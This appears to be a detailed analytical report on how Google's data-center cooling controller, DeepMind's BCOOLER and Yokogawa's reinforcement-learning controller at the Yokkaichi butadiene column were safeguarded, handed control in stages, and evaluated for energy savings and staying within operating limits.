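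Besides the interlocks, there are emergency shutoff devices and fire protection, which Yokogawa says operate together with CENTUM VP. A general Yokogawa product brochure describes a separate safety control station that detects abnormal conditions and is certified to safety integrity level 3 (SIL 3) of an international standard. The brochure doesn't establish that the Yokkaichi column has one, although the staff say their plant has safety instrumentation.

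### Which model errors could each layer catch?

The table sorts the layers by when they act. Some check a command before the equipment moves, and others respond after a reading has gone wrong. The last column is an analysis of what each layer could catch, not a record of what it caught.

| Layer | System | When it acts | Model errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' constraint list | Google | Before the command leaves the cloud | Those that lead to a forbidden command |
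| Local control system's check | Google | Before the equipment moves | The same, plus faults in the cloud software or connection |
| Building management system's checks | BCOOLER | Before the equipment moves | Those that lead to a command the building's rules forbid |
| Rule-based limits | ENEOS | Before the valves move | Those that lead to a valve setting outside the limits |
| Interlocks | ENEOS | Before an operation starts, or once a reading reaches a trip point | Those that bring the column to a dangerous measured condition |
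| Monitoring and failover | Google | After a breach | Those that show up in a monitored reading |
| Automatic removal | BCOOLER | After a breach larger than the tolerance | Large errors about a measured limit |
| Human override | All three | Before or after a breach | Those that look wrong to someone watching |
| Emergency shutdown | ENEOS | When an accident threatens | Only those severe enough to endanger the plant |

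The layers that act after a breach handle most constraint exploitation, in which the optimizer picks commands that the model wrongly predicts will keep the plant within its limits. The fixed checks don't catch these commands because the optimizer chooses only among permitted ones, so the error appears only when a reading crosses a limit. The fixed checks still reduce the damage by ruling out extreme commands.

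Interlocks are a poor defense against small errors because engineers set them to protect people and equipment. A policy that had learned from its simulator to use too little steam could make impure product all day without tripping an interlock. Operators would find out from an analysis of the product.

An optimizer can also weaken the protection a safety system provides, without changing the system, by operating the plant closer to its limits. A SIL 3 function must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases where it is needed. If the dangerous condition arises once in ten years, that allows an average of one failure in 10,000 years. If a new controller brings the condition about once a year, the same standard allows one failure in 1,000 years. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". That principle is sound, but protection also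 depends on how often the other barriers have to act. No source gives the number of alarms or interlock trips before and after the policy took over.

### The sensor that defined the limit

Layers that respond to a breach need a sensor to detect it. The chiller discussed earlier had its own sensor, which read 2°F above the master sensor, so BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint brought the master reading to its 45°F limit. Luo and colleagues present this as an optimization that corrected for a miscalibrated sensor.

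They were right if the master sensor was accurate. The other possibilities in the table below come from analysis, and Luo and colleagues do not report that any of them occurred.

| Source of the 2°F difference | Real water temperature with a 45°F setpoint | Real water temperature with a 47°F setpoint | Master reading with a 47°F setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2°F too high | 43°F | 45°F | 45°F |
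| Chiller sensor reads 1°F too high and master sensor 1°F too low | 44°F | 46°F | 45°F |
| Master sensor reads 2°F too low | 45°F | 47°F | 45°F |

None of these safeguards would have caught an error in the master sensor. If that sensor was the faulty one, BCOOLER's setting would have put the water 2°F over the real limit while every check that used the sensor showed compliance. The ten networks would have agreed, because they had learned to predict the master sensor's reading and were predicting it correctly. The uncertainty margin would have been small, and the automatic removal rule would not have been triggered. The action bounds would not have helped, since they allowed setpoints up to 52°F.

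This differs slightly from constraint exploitation as defined earlier, because the error would be in the sensor's measurement of the water temperature, not in the model's prediction of the sensor reading. The optimizer would still warm the water because a false temperature made that look allowed.

Daily retraining would make this problem worse. If the master sensor drifted downward by 0.1°F a month, the networks would learn the new relationship, and BCOOLER could raise the chiller's setpoint by the same 0.1°F to keep the reading at 45°F. After 20 months, the water would be 2°F too warm. A program with a fixed chiller setpoint would not follow the drift, because the chiller regulates itself by its own sensor. If the master sensor drifted upward instead, BCOOLER would overcool the water, which would waste energy but would not break any limits.

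The team's automatic data checks would probably miss such a drift, because a slow drift leaves no gap, jump or impossible value. Sensors at the first site had gone missing, jumped, stuck at one value or given physically impossible readings, and similar faults appeared during live control. The software detected many of these and filled short gaps with recent measurements.

### What would independent sensors add?

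If two sensors on the same water disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. BCOOLER's sites had more than two sensors. All the chillers feed one common pipe, so when only one chiller is running, its sensor and the master sensor should read about the same. Luo and colleagues plotted these pairs of readings to show the drift. At the site with three chillers, the same comparison could indicate which sensor was wrong. If one chiller's sensor reads 2°F above the master and the other two match the master, the first chiller's sensor is probably wrong. If all three read 2°F above the master, the master is more likely to be wrong.

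How much likelier depends on how often sensors fail. Suppose each of the four sensors independently has a 5% chance of reading 2°F too high, a 5% chance of reading 2°F too low and a 90% chance of being right. If all three chiller sensors read 2°F above the master, there are two explanations:

- The master reads too low and the others are right, with a probability of 0.05 × 0.9³, or 3.6%.
- All three chiller sensors read too high and the master is right, with a probability of 0.05³ × 0.9, or 0.011%.

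The first explanation is about 320 times as likely as the second. With only one chiller to compare, the two would be equally likely. The advantage disappears if the errors are not independent, for example because a technician calibrated all three chiller sensors against the same faulty thermometer. Luo and colleagues also note that even perfectly calibrated sensors may differ, because they measure the water at slightly different places.

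A cautious rule would apply the 45°F limit to whichever sensor reads higher until someone determines which one is right. BCOOLER would then have kept the chiller at 45°F, and the water would have stayed within the limit as long as at least one of the two sensors was not reading low. If the master sensor was right, the water would have been 2°F colder than necessary, and the plant would have lost the saving BCOOLER had found.

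In a building, room temperature and humidity sensors would catch errors that all the water sensors share, because they measure what the limit is meant to protect. Room conditions respond more slowly than the water and are also affected by crowds and open doors, so these sensors are better at exposing a lasting error than a brief one.

A safety system can also have its own instruments. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, is the English version of the case summaries that cover the Yokkaichi controller. In its diagram, three parallel paths carry input A to the learned component, input B to an external safety mechanism, and input C to independent systems such as interlocks. If the three inputs come from different instruments, a fault in one does not disable the other two. But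 the collection uses the same diagram for all seven examples, and the Yokkaichi entry gives details only for the learned component's path, so it doesn't show which instruments the column's interlocks use.

Even a separate instrument would catch only large errors if its trip point were far from normal operation. Suppose the column's level gauge read 5 points too low, so the policy held the real level at 55 while the screen showed 50. An independent switch that trips at 80 would keep the column from flooding, but it would not detect this error.

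## By what steps were the controllers given control?

Checks on commands and sensor readings stay the same throughout a controller's deployment, but the people who run the plant can let it do more without their approval as they learn how it behaves. Google took a little over three years to go from a model that only predicted energy use to a controller that operated the cooling equipment. At the butadiene column in Yokkaichi, direct control began 17 months after the project started.

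### Google, 2014 to 2018

Jim Gao built his PUE model as a "20 percent project", which Google lets employees pursue alongside their regular jobs. The model was not connected to the plant's controls, and engineers used it to try out changes before making them by ordinary means. Kava says that in early 2014, Google had to take some servers offline for a few days, which would normally make the data center less efficient. The team used the model to choose a temporary cooling setup that reduced the effect on PUE. Because the load was unusual, this was a small test of the model outside its ordinary data, but Kava does not compare the predicted PUE with the measured one.

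By 2016 the neural networks were recommending actions, and operators vetted each one and carried it out. DeepMind tested this at a live data center by turning the recommendations on and off. Evans and Gao published a graph of a typical test day, on which PUE dropped sharply when the recommendations came on and rose again as soon as they went off. A saving that existed only in the model would not have lowered the measured PUE. But the graph plots only PUE, so it can't show how close temperatures and pressures came to their limits, which is where constraint exploitation would appear.

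*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), Google's version of the DeepMind post, reports that the operators had learned new practices from the recommendations but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They then asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

The later controller made 288 decisions a day. If operators had needed two minutes to read, judge and enter each one as a recommendation, the work would have taken 9.6 hours a day at every site. That workload would also weaken the check operators are supposed to provide, since a tired operator may approve the two-hundredth recommendation without much thought.

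Google announced direct control on August 17, 2018, but had begun it earlier. The graph in Gamble and Gao's post runs from September 2017 to July 2018, and they write that performance rose over the nine months after autonomous control launched, which puts the launch in about the autumn of 2017. By the announcement, the controller was running in "multiple" data centers. Operators no longer vetted each action, but Google had confined the controller to a narrower range of settings, which it said it would widen as the technology matured.

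### Yokkaichi, 2020 to 2023

Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa proposed the test in 2020 to JSR, which then owned the column, and Japan's economy ministry subsidized the test. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told Control Global that the team left alone the parts of the plant where PID control and advanced process control already worked well, and looked for a process that still needed frequent operator actions and had useful data. According to Yokogawa's case study, work started in August 2020, during the pandemic. The two teams met online every week and first met in person at the final debriefing.

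After checks against past and live data, the policy ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed the valve settings it proposed and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. Sakura said this lasted six months. Google's operators had found such work too laborious, but conventional rules would otherwise have run their data centers with no manual entry. The Yokkaichi operators were already adjusting these two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, so entering the policy's settings probably added little work.

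It is unclear when the six-month operator review took place. The ministries' case summary of March 2021 already describes operators reviewing proposals, and direct control began ten months later. If the review was under way in March, it was over by about September, and the policy then spent several months out of use or under revision. If the review ran until direct control began, the summary described a plan. The dates matter because weather was the column's main disturbance. A review starting in March would have included no winter, and one ending in mid-January would have included only about half of one.

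The policy then controlled the column for 35 days (840 hours) in the coldest part of the year, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, sending its settings to the valves without anyone entering them. In its 2022 announcement, Yokogawa wrote that operators only had to monitor the column and that "basically, no human intervention was required". Sakura later said more firmly that there was no manual takeover.

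Operators phoned to ask whether to stop the AI. In their interview with Yokogawa, the plant's staff attributed these calls to early nerves and said that the operators were now comfortable leaving the valves to the policy. But the calls came after the long review that, according to Sakura, had helped operators understand and trust the model.

One possible reason is that advisory mode had not shown them everything. The staff say a person cannot operate both valves at once and the policy can, so operators who typed in one value and then the other would not have seen the valves move together. Some of the callers may also have had little part in the review. Watching a valve move by itself is also different from moving it after deciding that the number looks reasonable.

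In the same interview, the staff said they had "no worries at all" about letting AI control the plant, and they rated the current model's reliability at 100%. Yokogawa published the interview to promote its product, so this praise is weak evidence. The calls are stronger evidence, because a seller has little reason to make them up.

The plant shut down for scheduled maintenance after the run, and on April 1, 2022 the business became ENEOS Materials. The field test then resumed and continued for almost a year. On March 30, 2023, the two companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the controller. Yokogawa, citing the market-research firm IoT Analytics, called this the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant.

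### Did the same model come back after the shutdown?

Yokogawa's two accounts of the policy's return are hard to reconcile. The company said in its 2023 announcement that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified, but wrote in an undated case study that a modified version started in April 2022. Donepudi and colleagues, who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, agree with the announcement, writing in 2025 that the model resumed operation after the restart without retraining.

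The accounts could refer to different shutdowns, but the 2023 announcement mentions only one, between the 35-day run and the rest of the field test. That shutdown is probably the one in the case study.

The old policy may have restarted, run the modified plant for a few weeks, and then been replaced by the new version. This is possible but tight, because the plant also had to finish its maintenance and restart in the 68 days between the end of the run and the end of April. "Same model" may also have meant, loosely, that the algorithm and most of the settings stayed the same. Changing the reward would have required new training in the simulator, which would contradict Donepudi and colleagues, but changing a limit on the policy's outputs would not. The case study is probably the best guide to what was running from April onward, because it is the most specific of the three, giving a month and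 describing what went into the modification.

If a new version did take over, the 35 days and the following year are evidence about different policies, and the year doesn't show that either policy kept working through a change to the plant.

A new version also cannot have spent another six months in advisory mode, because at most 68 days were available. The engineers may have considered the modification too small to need a long review. No account describes how they tested it before it took control of the valves.

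### What could each stage reveal about model error?

When a model only makes predictions, engineers can check them against what happens under the settings that people choose. In advisory mode, they can also check predictions for recommended settings that people would not have chosen but are willing to try. If people refuse a recommendation, the model's prediction for it remains untested. They are most likely to refuse strange recommendations, which include most cases of constraint exploitation.

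In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations. Of these, 950 look ordinary, and 1% of them would break a limit. The other 50 look surprising, and 20% of them would break a limit. Under direct control, about 20 of the 1,000 actions would break a limit. In advisory mode, if the operators accept every ordinary action and ten of the surprising ones, they will see about 12 violations, which is about 40% fewer per action. There is also about a one in nine chance that none of the ten surprising actions causes a violation, which would make the surprising advice look safe. If operators pick the ten that seem safest, the sample will be even more misleading.

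Google's operators accepted some unfamiliar advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, so they were not just approving what they would have done anyway. But neither company published the share of proposals that operators refused, or their reasons. That information would have been valuable, because each refusal marked a case where an experienced person thought the model was wrong.

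Advisory mode also adds a delay, because the plant's state changes while an operator reads a proposal and types it in. At Yokkaichi this may have made the policy look slightly worse than it was, or hidden a problem that would appear only when it acted quickly and often. For example, a policy that reacts too strongly to each change in the level might look fine at the pace of a person's typing but overshoot when it acts directly.

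Under direct control, the plant carries out every action the optimizer selects, including surprising ones. Model errors then show up in the readings, but they also affect how the plant runs. Gamble and Gao's graph shows that the training data for Google's controller grew from roughly 12 million examples in September 2017 to over 80 million by the following July.

The 68 million new examples cannot all be separate decisions. A site that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 86,000 in ten months, so 68 million would have required nearly 800 sites. Google must have counted something finer, such as a reading every few seconds or a separate example for each machine. Many such examples are nearly copies of one another, so the number of independent tests of the model was far smaller.

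The data also came mostly from inside the narrower range of settings. They could show that the model was reliable there, but they are much weaker evidence about settings outside it, which Google planned to allow later. Each widening of the range would therefore be a new handover that relied on untested predictions, and the safest approach would be to widen it in small steps, with time to collect data after each one.

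### What evidence supported each step?

| Step | Date | Published in support | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: predictions to recommendations | 2014–2016 | Prediction error on recorded PUE | Error for settings nobody had tried |
| Google: recommendations to direct control | About autumn 2017 | Energy savings and the operators' request | Refused recommendations, broken limits |
| Yokkaichi: simulator to advisory mode | By 2021 | The questions asked in checks on past and live data | Pass marks, simulator error |
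| Yokkaichi: advisory mode to direct control | January 2022 | Six months of review and veteran operators' approval | Refused settings and later changes to the policy |
| Yokkaichi: 35-day run to year-long test | April 2022 | 840 hours without a manual takeover | Tests of the new version |
| Yokkaichi: year-long test to formal adoption | March 2023 | Nearly a year of stable operation | Number of alarms and interlock trips |

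Google's published reason for direct control was largely convenience, since the operators wanted the savings without the work. The savings show that the model was right about energy, but not that it was right about the limits. Google may well have had internal temperature records from the recommendation stage that settled the question, but it did not publish them.

Yokogawa published more about its procedure but almost nothing about the results that let the policy pass each stage. Asking veteran operators whether they were satisfied with the policy's instructions is a reasonable check, though it favors a policy that behaves like them. The only numerical criterion in any of the accounts is the 30-day target that Chemical Processing reported.

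The 35-day trial is good evidence against frequent problems, but weaker evidence against rarer ones. If a problem serious enough to force a takeover occurred at random, once every 12 days on average, the operators would have only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 35 days. If it occurred once every 35 days on average, that chance would be 37%. For a problem that occurs once every four months on average, it would take a full year to bring the chance of seeing none down to about 5%.

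But problems that depend on the weather do not occur at random. A simulator error that matters only in August could not have appeared in the 35-day run, which ended in February. The year-long test, during which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, was therefore a much better basis for formal adoption.

### Where both controllers stand now

The Yokkaichi controller was still in use in 2026. Sakura told an audience at YNOW2026, Yokogawa's user conference, that it had operated for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model. Control Global's report of the talk doesn't mention how many versions ran in that time. In the case study, the staff said that they were building a new model and could go back to the current one if it didn't work, so the four years may cover several policies. Keeping the old policy available makes a new one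 less risky to try, as long as the plant hasn't changed too much since the old one last ran.

The staff also told Yokogawa that they wanted to use the controller on the polymerization process downstream, which they expected to be difficult. Sakura's talk still covered only the one column. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a new release of CENTUM, the DCS product line used at Yokkaichi, that includes AI functions as standard and supports AI control, with a sale date of November 19, 2026.

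Google's controller is harder to trace. *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, Google's current web page on data-center sustainability, gives an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centers in 2025 and does not mention the controller. The page is mostly about clean energy and water, so the omission isn't evidence that Google stopped using the controller. The average PUE can't show whether the controller is still in use, because it also depends on new buildings, new servers and the weather.

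Trade publications rely on older material. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the system in the present tense and says Google had deployed it across its global data centers beginning in 2016. Evans and Gao's 2016 post describes a test at one live data center and a plan for a wider rollout, and in 2018 Gasparik and colleagues claimed only "multiple" data centers. The magazine may have had newer information, but it names no source in that passage. As the Uptime Institute noted in *AI cooling optimization* (2026), the industry's best-known benchmark is still Google's 2016 result, which dates from the stage when operators vetted and carried out the actions.

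In 2018 Google said that it would widen the controller's bounds, but none of these publications reports that it has done so.

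## Did the measures keep the plants within their limits, and at what cost?

All three projects published their energy savings as percentages, but they published much less about limits. Only BCOOLER's developers compared how often the learned controller and the conventional program kept sensor readings within limits, and they showed the result for one of their two sites. Energy savings don't show whether a plant stayed within its limits, because a controller can also save energy by violating them. If a model error lets the cooling water run a degree too warm, for example, the plant still uses less electricity.

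### One test day in 2016

Evans and Gao wrote at the start of their post that DeepMind's recommendations had cut Google's cooling energy by "up to 40 percent". Further down, they made the stronger claim that the system achieved 40% consistently. They equated this with a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the energy a data center uses beyond what its computers need. The two figures imply that cooling made up about 37.5% of the overhead at that site. If the site's PUE had been 1.10 (an invented figure), the recommendations would have lowered it to 1.085 and saved about 1.4% of the site's electricity.

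The published evidence is a graph of PUE on one test day, when the new settings were switched on and off. This design is reasonable because weather and server load change little in the minutes around a switch, so a sharp drop in PUE at that moment probably came from the new settings.

However, a cooling plant stores cold, which can exaggerate both jumps. If the recommendations raised the water temperature, the chillers had less heat to remove while the water warmed up. When the operators went back to their usual settings, the chillers would have had to cool the water again, temporarily pushing PUE above its normal level. In the graph, PUE stayed low until the team switched the recommendations off, so stored cold is unlikely to explain the whole saving.

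Evans and Gao called the day typical and said that the site had reached its lowest PUE ever. They did not publish the number of test days, the range of results, or any measured temperatures or pressures.

### The publication promised in 2016

Evans and Gao promised to explain their method in an upcoming publication, but no paper with the design, data and results of the 2016 test appears to have followed. DeepMind's patent does not establish which version of its method was used in that test. The 2022 BCOOLER paper, by Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google, cites the 2018 blog post as its source on the data-center controller, which suggests that there was no fuller public account to cite.

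According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026), Lazic, Lu and colleagues criticized the 40% claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The paper cited for this, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, is by Google researchers and is about controlling fans and water valves on a server floor. The attribution looks doubtful, because that paper says DeepMind's work demonstrated an improvement in PUE and presents its own controller as complementary.

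The criticism is fair, because nobody outside Google can rerun the analysis without the sensor records, and a blog post does not go through peer review. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), by Lazic and colleagues, was peer reviewed. One reviewer asked for a comparison with DeepMind's system or an explanation of why none was possible, according to the reports on NIPS's page for the paper. The paper's experiments compare the new controller with the PID controllers already in the building.

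Weak sourcing is common in this area. The non-profit Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) examined more than 150 claims about AI's climate benefits and concluded that most had weak evidence or none. According to Euronews (2026), 26% of the claims cited published academic papers and 36% cited nothing. In a survey of field deployments of reinforcement learning, Rawat counts BCOOLER as the evidence for commercial cooling but leaves out Google's data centers unless a public primary source establishes that they used a reinforcement-learning controller.

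### Why did savings rise from 12% to 30%?

For direct control, Gamble and Gao measured kilowatts per ton, the power a plant draws for each ton of cooling it delivers. This improved by 12% at launch and around 30% nine months later, compared with a historical baseline from before AI control. They explained the rise by saying that such systems "get better over time with more data", and their graph shows the number of training examples increasing over the same months.

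The weather also changed over those months, since the controller started in about the autumn of 2017 and then ran through a winter. The colder winter water that surprised the operator Dan Fuenffinger required cold weather, however much data the controller had. The group of sites may also have changed, since Gamble and Gao don't say when each data center joined. Google may already have begun to widen the controller's bounds, too.

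The way Google plotted the results may have produced some of the rise. The graph shows "trailing twelve-month AI performance", so each point averages the previous year. Nine months after launch, a full year's average would still include three months from before direct control. Suppose the recommendations had already made the plant 12% better than the baseline before launch, and direct control gave 30% from its first day. The trailing average would climb steadily from 12% to 25.5% in nine months, even though the controller had learned nothing. Gamble and Gao don't say whether the average includes the earlier months. If it covers only the months under direct control, the first points rest on very little data from a single season.

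Such comparisons depend heavily on operating conditions. Lazic and colleagues, also at Google, ran three versions of their controller for about a day each. The best version cost 84.3 (in the paper's units) to run when the servers were at 70% of their maximum load or less, and 142.4 when the load was higher, with water of similar temperature entering the floor. On average, it cost only 0.6% less than a version trained on old operating records. The gap grew to 7% when the researchers counted only the moments when both temperature and pressure were close to their targets. Cost figures are therefore hard to interpret without a record of how well the controller was meeting its targets.

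BCOOLER's savings also grew during its trial. Luo and colleagues offered three possible reasons, but did not choose among them: a better model trained on more data, software fixes during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room for savings. At either company, alternating days between a frozen copy of the first model and the updated one would have separated the effect of learning from the effect of the weather.

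The colder winter water is mildly reassuring because it moves the plant away from its upper temperature limit, so a model that underestimated temperatures near that limit can't explain this saving. But it is one operator's example, and Google did not say how much of the 30% saving came from it.

### BCOOLER's alternating days

Luo and colleagues ran the best-designed test of the three. At each of two sites, BCOOLER and the conventional program (SOO) controlled the chiller plant on alternate days for three months, so both ran in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also ran on every day of the week.

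The developers discarded the two hours of data after each handover, about 8% of the total. They sorted the remaining hours by outside temperature and building load, compared the two controllers only within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat matches the 9% to the university campus and the 13% to the mixed-use building, based on the order in which the paper introduces the sites.

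The SOO was a demanding baseline because Trane and the developers had tuned it while preparing the buildings for the trial. Luo and colleagues expect that BCOOLER would save more against an average, untuned plant.

The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, and smaller when the equipment ran near capacity, which left little to optimize. The trials took place in what Luo and colleagues call the shoulder season, between the warm and cool parts of the year, so the published averages are not annual figures. A hypothetical plant that saves 15% in cool hours and 5% in hot ones would average 9% over a season with 40% cool hours, but 6% over a summer with 10% cool hours.

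Alternating days also cannot remove every effect of one controller on the other. Two hours is probably enough for the effect on the water in the pipes to wear off, but walls and floors hold heat for longer. If BCOOLER left a building slightly warmer at the end of its day, the SOO would have had to remove that heat the next day, making BCOOLER look better than it was. The paper does not report room temperatures at each handover, which would show whether this happened.

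Some of the saving came from settings that were not near a limit on the chilled water. BCOOLER often made the cooling towers work harder than the SOO did, which sent colder water to the chillers and cut the power they needed. The SOO held this condenser-water temperature fixed. Luo and colleagues compared a few moments with similar weather, load, number of running chillers and supply temperature, and found that lower condenser-water settings went with lower power for the whole plant. The best setting balances tower power against chiller power, so an error in predicting a constraint isn't needed to explain the gain. By contrast, the savings from raising the supply water to its 45°F limit depend directly on that limit and on the sensor that measures the water temperature.

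### Did BCOOLER stay within its limits?

BCOOLER satisfied the 24 constraints on sensor readings most of the time, at a rate comparable to the SOO's, averaged over one of the two trials. This is weaker than the claim in Luo and colleagues' abstract that BCOOLER reduced energy use while satisfying the system's constraints.

Matching the SOO is a sensible standard, since the building was already operating at that level of performance. Both controllers broke the few limits that were too tight. If Trane and the developers corrected those limits during the trial, the averages combine results measured against the old and new limits.

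An average rate also leaves out how large and how long the violations were. A controller that satisfies a limit 98% of the time over 45 days violates it for about 22 hours, which could be hundreds of brief crossings by a tenth of a degree or one very uncomfortable day. Luo and colleagues infer that the occupants were as comfortable as before because BCOOLER stayed within the limits, but they do not report any data on complaints or room conditions.

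The two-hour rule could have excluded some of BCOOLER's worst periods from the results. Each automatic removal of BCOOLER after a large breach was also a handover to the SOO. If the developers dropped the two hours after these removals too, they left out time when the water was still too warm because of BCOOLER's decisions. If they kept those hours, they counted the warm water against the SOO. Either choice would distort a comparison of how well the two controllers kept within limits. The paper does not explain how the team treated automatic removals, or whether the two-hour rule applied to the constraint results at all.

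Luo and colleagues did not run ablations, which remove one part of a system to measure its effect. They list eight mitigations, including the rules for the number of chillers and the revised constraints. Testing each one for three months at a single site would have taken two years, even without trying any combinations. The list leaves out the uncertainty margin and the action bounds, which were part of the basic algorithm and would have needed their own tests.

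They also reported some failures that a company could easily have left out, such as the control steps with no legal action, which makes their claim of comparable performance more believable. Still, as Rawat puts it, the evidence is "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout".

### Steam and product quality at Yokkaichi

The 35-day run in 2022 produced no savings figure. Yokogawa listed results under a heading about comparison with conventional control, but every entry is qualitative, such as stable production of good-quality product. Under safety, the company argued that less manual work means fewer human errors, which is plausible but is a prediction rather than a measurement.

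Yokogawa reported that the learned controller used 40% less steam than manual control in the year-long test. A footnote defines the baseline as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level", so the saving applies to one use of steam on one column, not to all of the plant's steam. Yokogawa's later case study gives the 40% figure without that qualification.

Yokogawa calculated the fall in carbon dioxide emissions, also 40%, from the steam, so it is not a separate result. The company did not describe the earlier period or say whether it adjusted for weather and production. Operators and the policy did not take turns running the plant the way the two controllers did in the BCOOLER trials, so a milder year or lower output could account for some of the difference.

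The column may also have used as much heat as before, despite the 40% cut in steam, because the controller's task was to get as much heat as possible from waste heat and the rest from steam. For example, if manual control took five units of heat from waste heat and five from steam, moving two units from steam to waste heat would cut steam by 40% without changing the total. This matters for constraint exploitation because purifying butadiene with the same heat from a cheaper source is much less risky than purifying it with less heat.

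Steadier control can also save energy safely. Yokogawa says that advanced process control makes deviations smaller, which lets a plant run closer to its performance limits. Suppose the level strays up to 5 points from its target under manual control and up to 2 points under the policy. The target can then move 3 points closer to a limit without the level getting any closer to it than before. An optimizer that misjudged the limit would also move the target closer to it, so engineers would need the recorded levels, which Yokogawa has not published, to tell steadier control from a misjudged limit.

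The best evidence about whether the Yokkaichi plant stayed within its limits is the quality of its product. Yokogawa reported that the butadiene met shipping standards throughout the field test and that the controller eliminated off-specification product. Purity analysis doesn't depend on the simulator, so if the simulator had wrongly predicted that the column could run on much less heat, the error should have shown up in the product during nearly a year of operation.

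But product can pass at shipment even if the column briefly exceeded a limit. For example, if the limit on an impurity is 0.50% and the column's product contains 0.40% for 23 hours and 0.80% for one hour, a tank holding all 24 hours of production averages about 0.42% and passes. Yokogawa also did not say how much off-specification product the column had made under manual control, so we can't tell how large the improvement was.

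Yokogawa summed up the year as "No problems were observed" but did not define a problem. A flooded column would count, but a level that left the plus or minus 5% band for ten minutes, or an alarm that an operator acknowledged and cleared, might not. The two companies also evaluated their own project. The column's owner assessed the AI's safety and validity, and Yokogawa supplied the system. The owner had strong reason to avoid accidents, but it had also set the project's goals and wanted to extend AI control to other processes.

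### What would show which measure worked?

| | Google | BCOOLER | Yokkaichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings outside a limit | Not published | Average rates for one site | "No problems were observed" |
| Actions rejected as uncertain | Not published | Not published | No such check described |
| Returns to conventional or manual control | Not published | Some, without a count | None in the 35 days, according to the plant's staff; no count for the later year |
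| Independent audit of the running controller | Not published | Not published | Not published |

An empty cell in such a record can mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported it. Even a confirmed count of zero would not show which measure was responsible.

Two hypothetical plants show why. At the first, the optimizer would choose 1,000 actions a year that break a limit. The uncertainty check removes 990 of them, the local control system stops nine of the other ten, and one reaches the equipment. At the second, the cheapest operation is rarely near a limit, so the optimizer chooses only one such action a year, and neither safeguard catches it. Both plants therefore have one violation a year. Without the uncertainty check, the second plant would still have one, but the first would have about 100, provided that the local system still caught nine in ten.

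Google's and BCOOLER's plants sometimes seem to have resembled the second case, because the savings from winter water and cooler condenser water did not come from crossing a temperature limit. BCOOLER's supply water, which the controller tried to push to 45°F, resembles the first case. Without counts from each safeguard, nobody can tell how often either case arose.

A company can measure how often a safeguard changes a decision without running an extra experiment. BCOOLER's software filtered about 100,000 candidates every five minutes, so it could have recorded how many each rule removed and whether the final choice would have been different without the uncertainty margin.

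Records of rejected actions would not show whether the rejections were necessary, because those actions never reach the plant. A check that blocks 1,000 actions may have prevented 1,000 violations or none. To find out, the developers would have to carry out a few of the rejected actions under close supervision, starting with those that came closest to passing. BCOOLER's exploration did not do this, because it chose only among actions that had passed the check.

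### The price of restraint

Google published no estimate of the savings that its narrower range of settings gave up, but Jadhav and Liu calculated a price of this kind for a simulated copy of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They optimized the system in three ways:

- With pump flow as the only setting, it saved 20.4% of its energy.
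- With flow and water temperature together, it saved 30.1%.
- With both settings and a limit on how fast each could change, it saved 27.8%.

In this simulation, the limit on speed reduced the saving by 2.3 percentage points, or about 8% of the possible saving. Withholding water temperature from the controller reduced that possible saving by nearly a third. BCOOLER's developers both capped the size of each move and left the number of running chillers to fixed rules. The Frontier result suggests that the fixed rules may have reduced the saving more than the cap did, although the opposite could easily be true at a different plant.

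Keeping a safety margin at Frontier gives up little of the possible saving, partly because the pumps currently move 2.9 times the minimum thermally safe flow. If pump power rises with the cube of the flow, as Jadhav and Liu assume, cutting the flow to the minimum would save about 96% of the pump power, and stopping 20% above the minimum would still save about 93%. At a plant that already runs close to its limits, the same 20% margin could cancel most of the gain.

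The optimizer and the evaluation used the same equations. Jadhav and Liu consider this an advantage because the two cannot be inconsistent, but it also means that the results could not reveal model errors. On the real machine, the unrestricted optimizer might gain less than 30.1% or overheat something, so the gain lost by restricting it could be smaller than the simulation indicates.

Google reported savings of 40% with human-approved recommendations and 12% when the restricted controller took over, but the difference between these figures doesn't measure how much the restrictions reduced savings. The 40% describes cooling energy used during tests that switched recommendations on and off at one site, with a typical day as the published example. The 12% compares kilowatts per ton at launch with a historical baseline, possibly at several sites, so it adjusts for the amount of cooling delivered.

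The choice of baseline could even reverse the comparison. Suppose that a site used 100 units of cooling energy before 2016 and 60 with the recommendations. If the "historical baseline before AI control" is the older operation, a 12% improvement means 88 units, and the restrictions seem to have given up most of the earlier savings. If the baseline is the period with recommendations, 12% means about 53 units, and direct control was better on its first day than anything before it. Gamble and Gao don't specify which period they used.

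Whichever baseline is right, overheating the servers is a much bigger risk for a data center than losing some cooling savings. At the invented site with a PUE of 1.10, cooling uses about 3.4% of all the electricity, and the servers use most of the rest. Giving up 10 percentage points of cooling savings for tighter bounds would increase the site's electricity use by about 0.3%.

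## Do other deployed learned controllers rely on the same measures?

Learned controllers have also controlled server-floor air conditioning and part of a gas plant, and advised the operators of coal-fired boilers. Their developers used different combinations of the same four measures. Most limited the controller's commands or widened its role in steps, but none describes rejecting uncertain actions while the plant was running, as Google's controller and BCOOLER did. They dealt with model error earlier, through small experiments, penalties during training or tests in a simulator.

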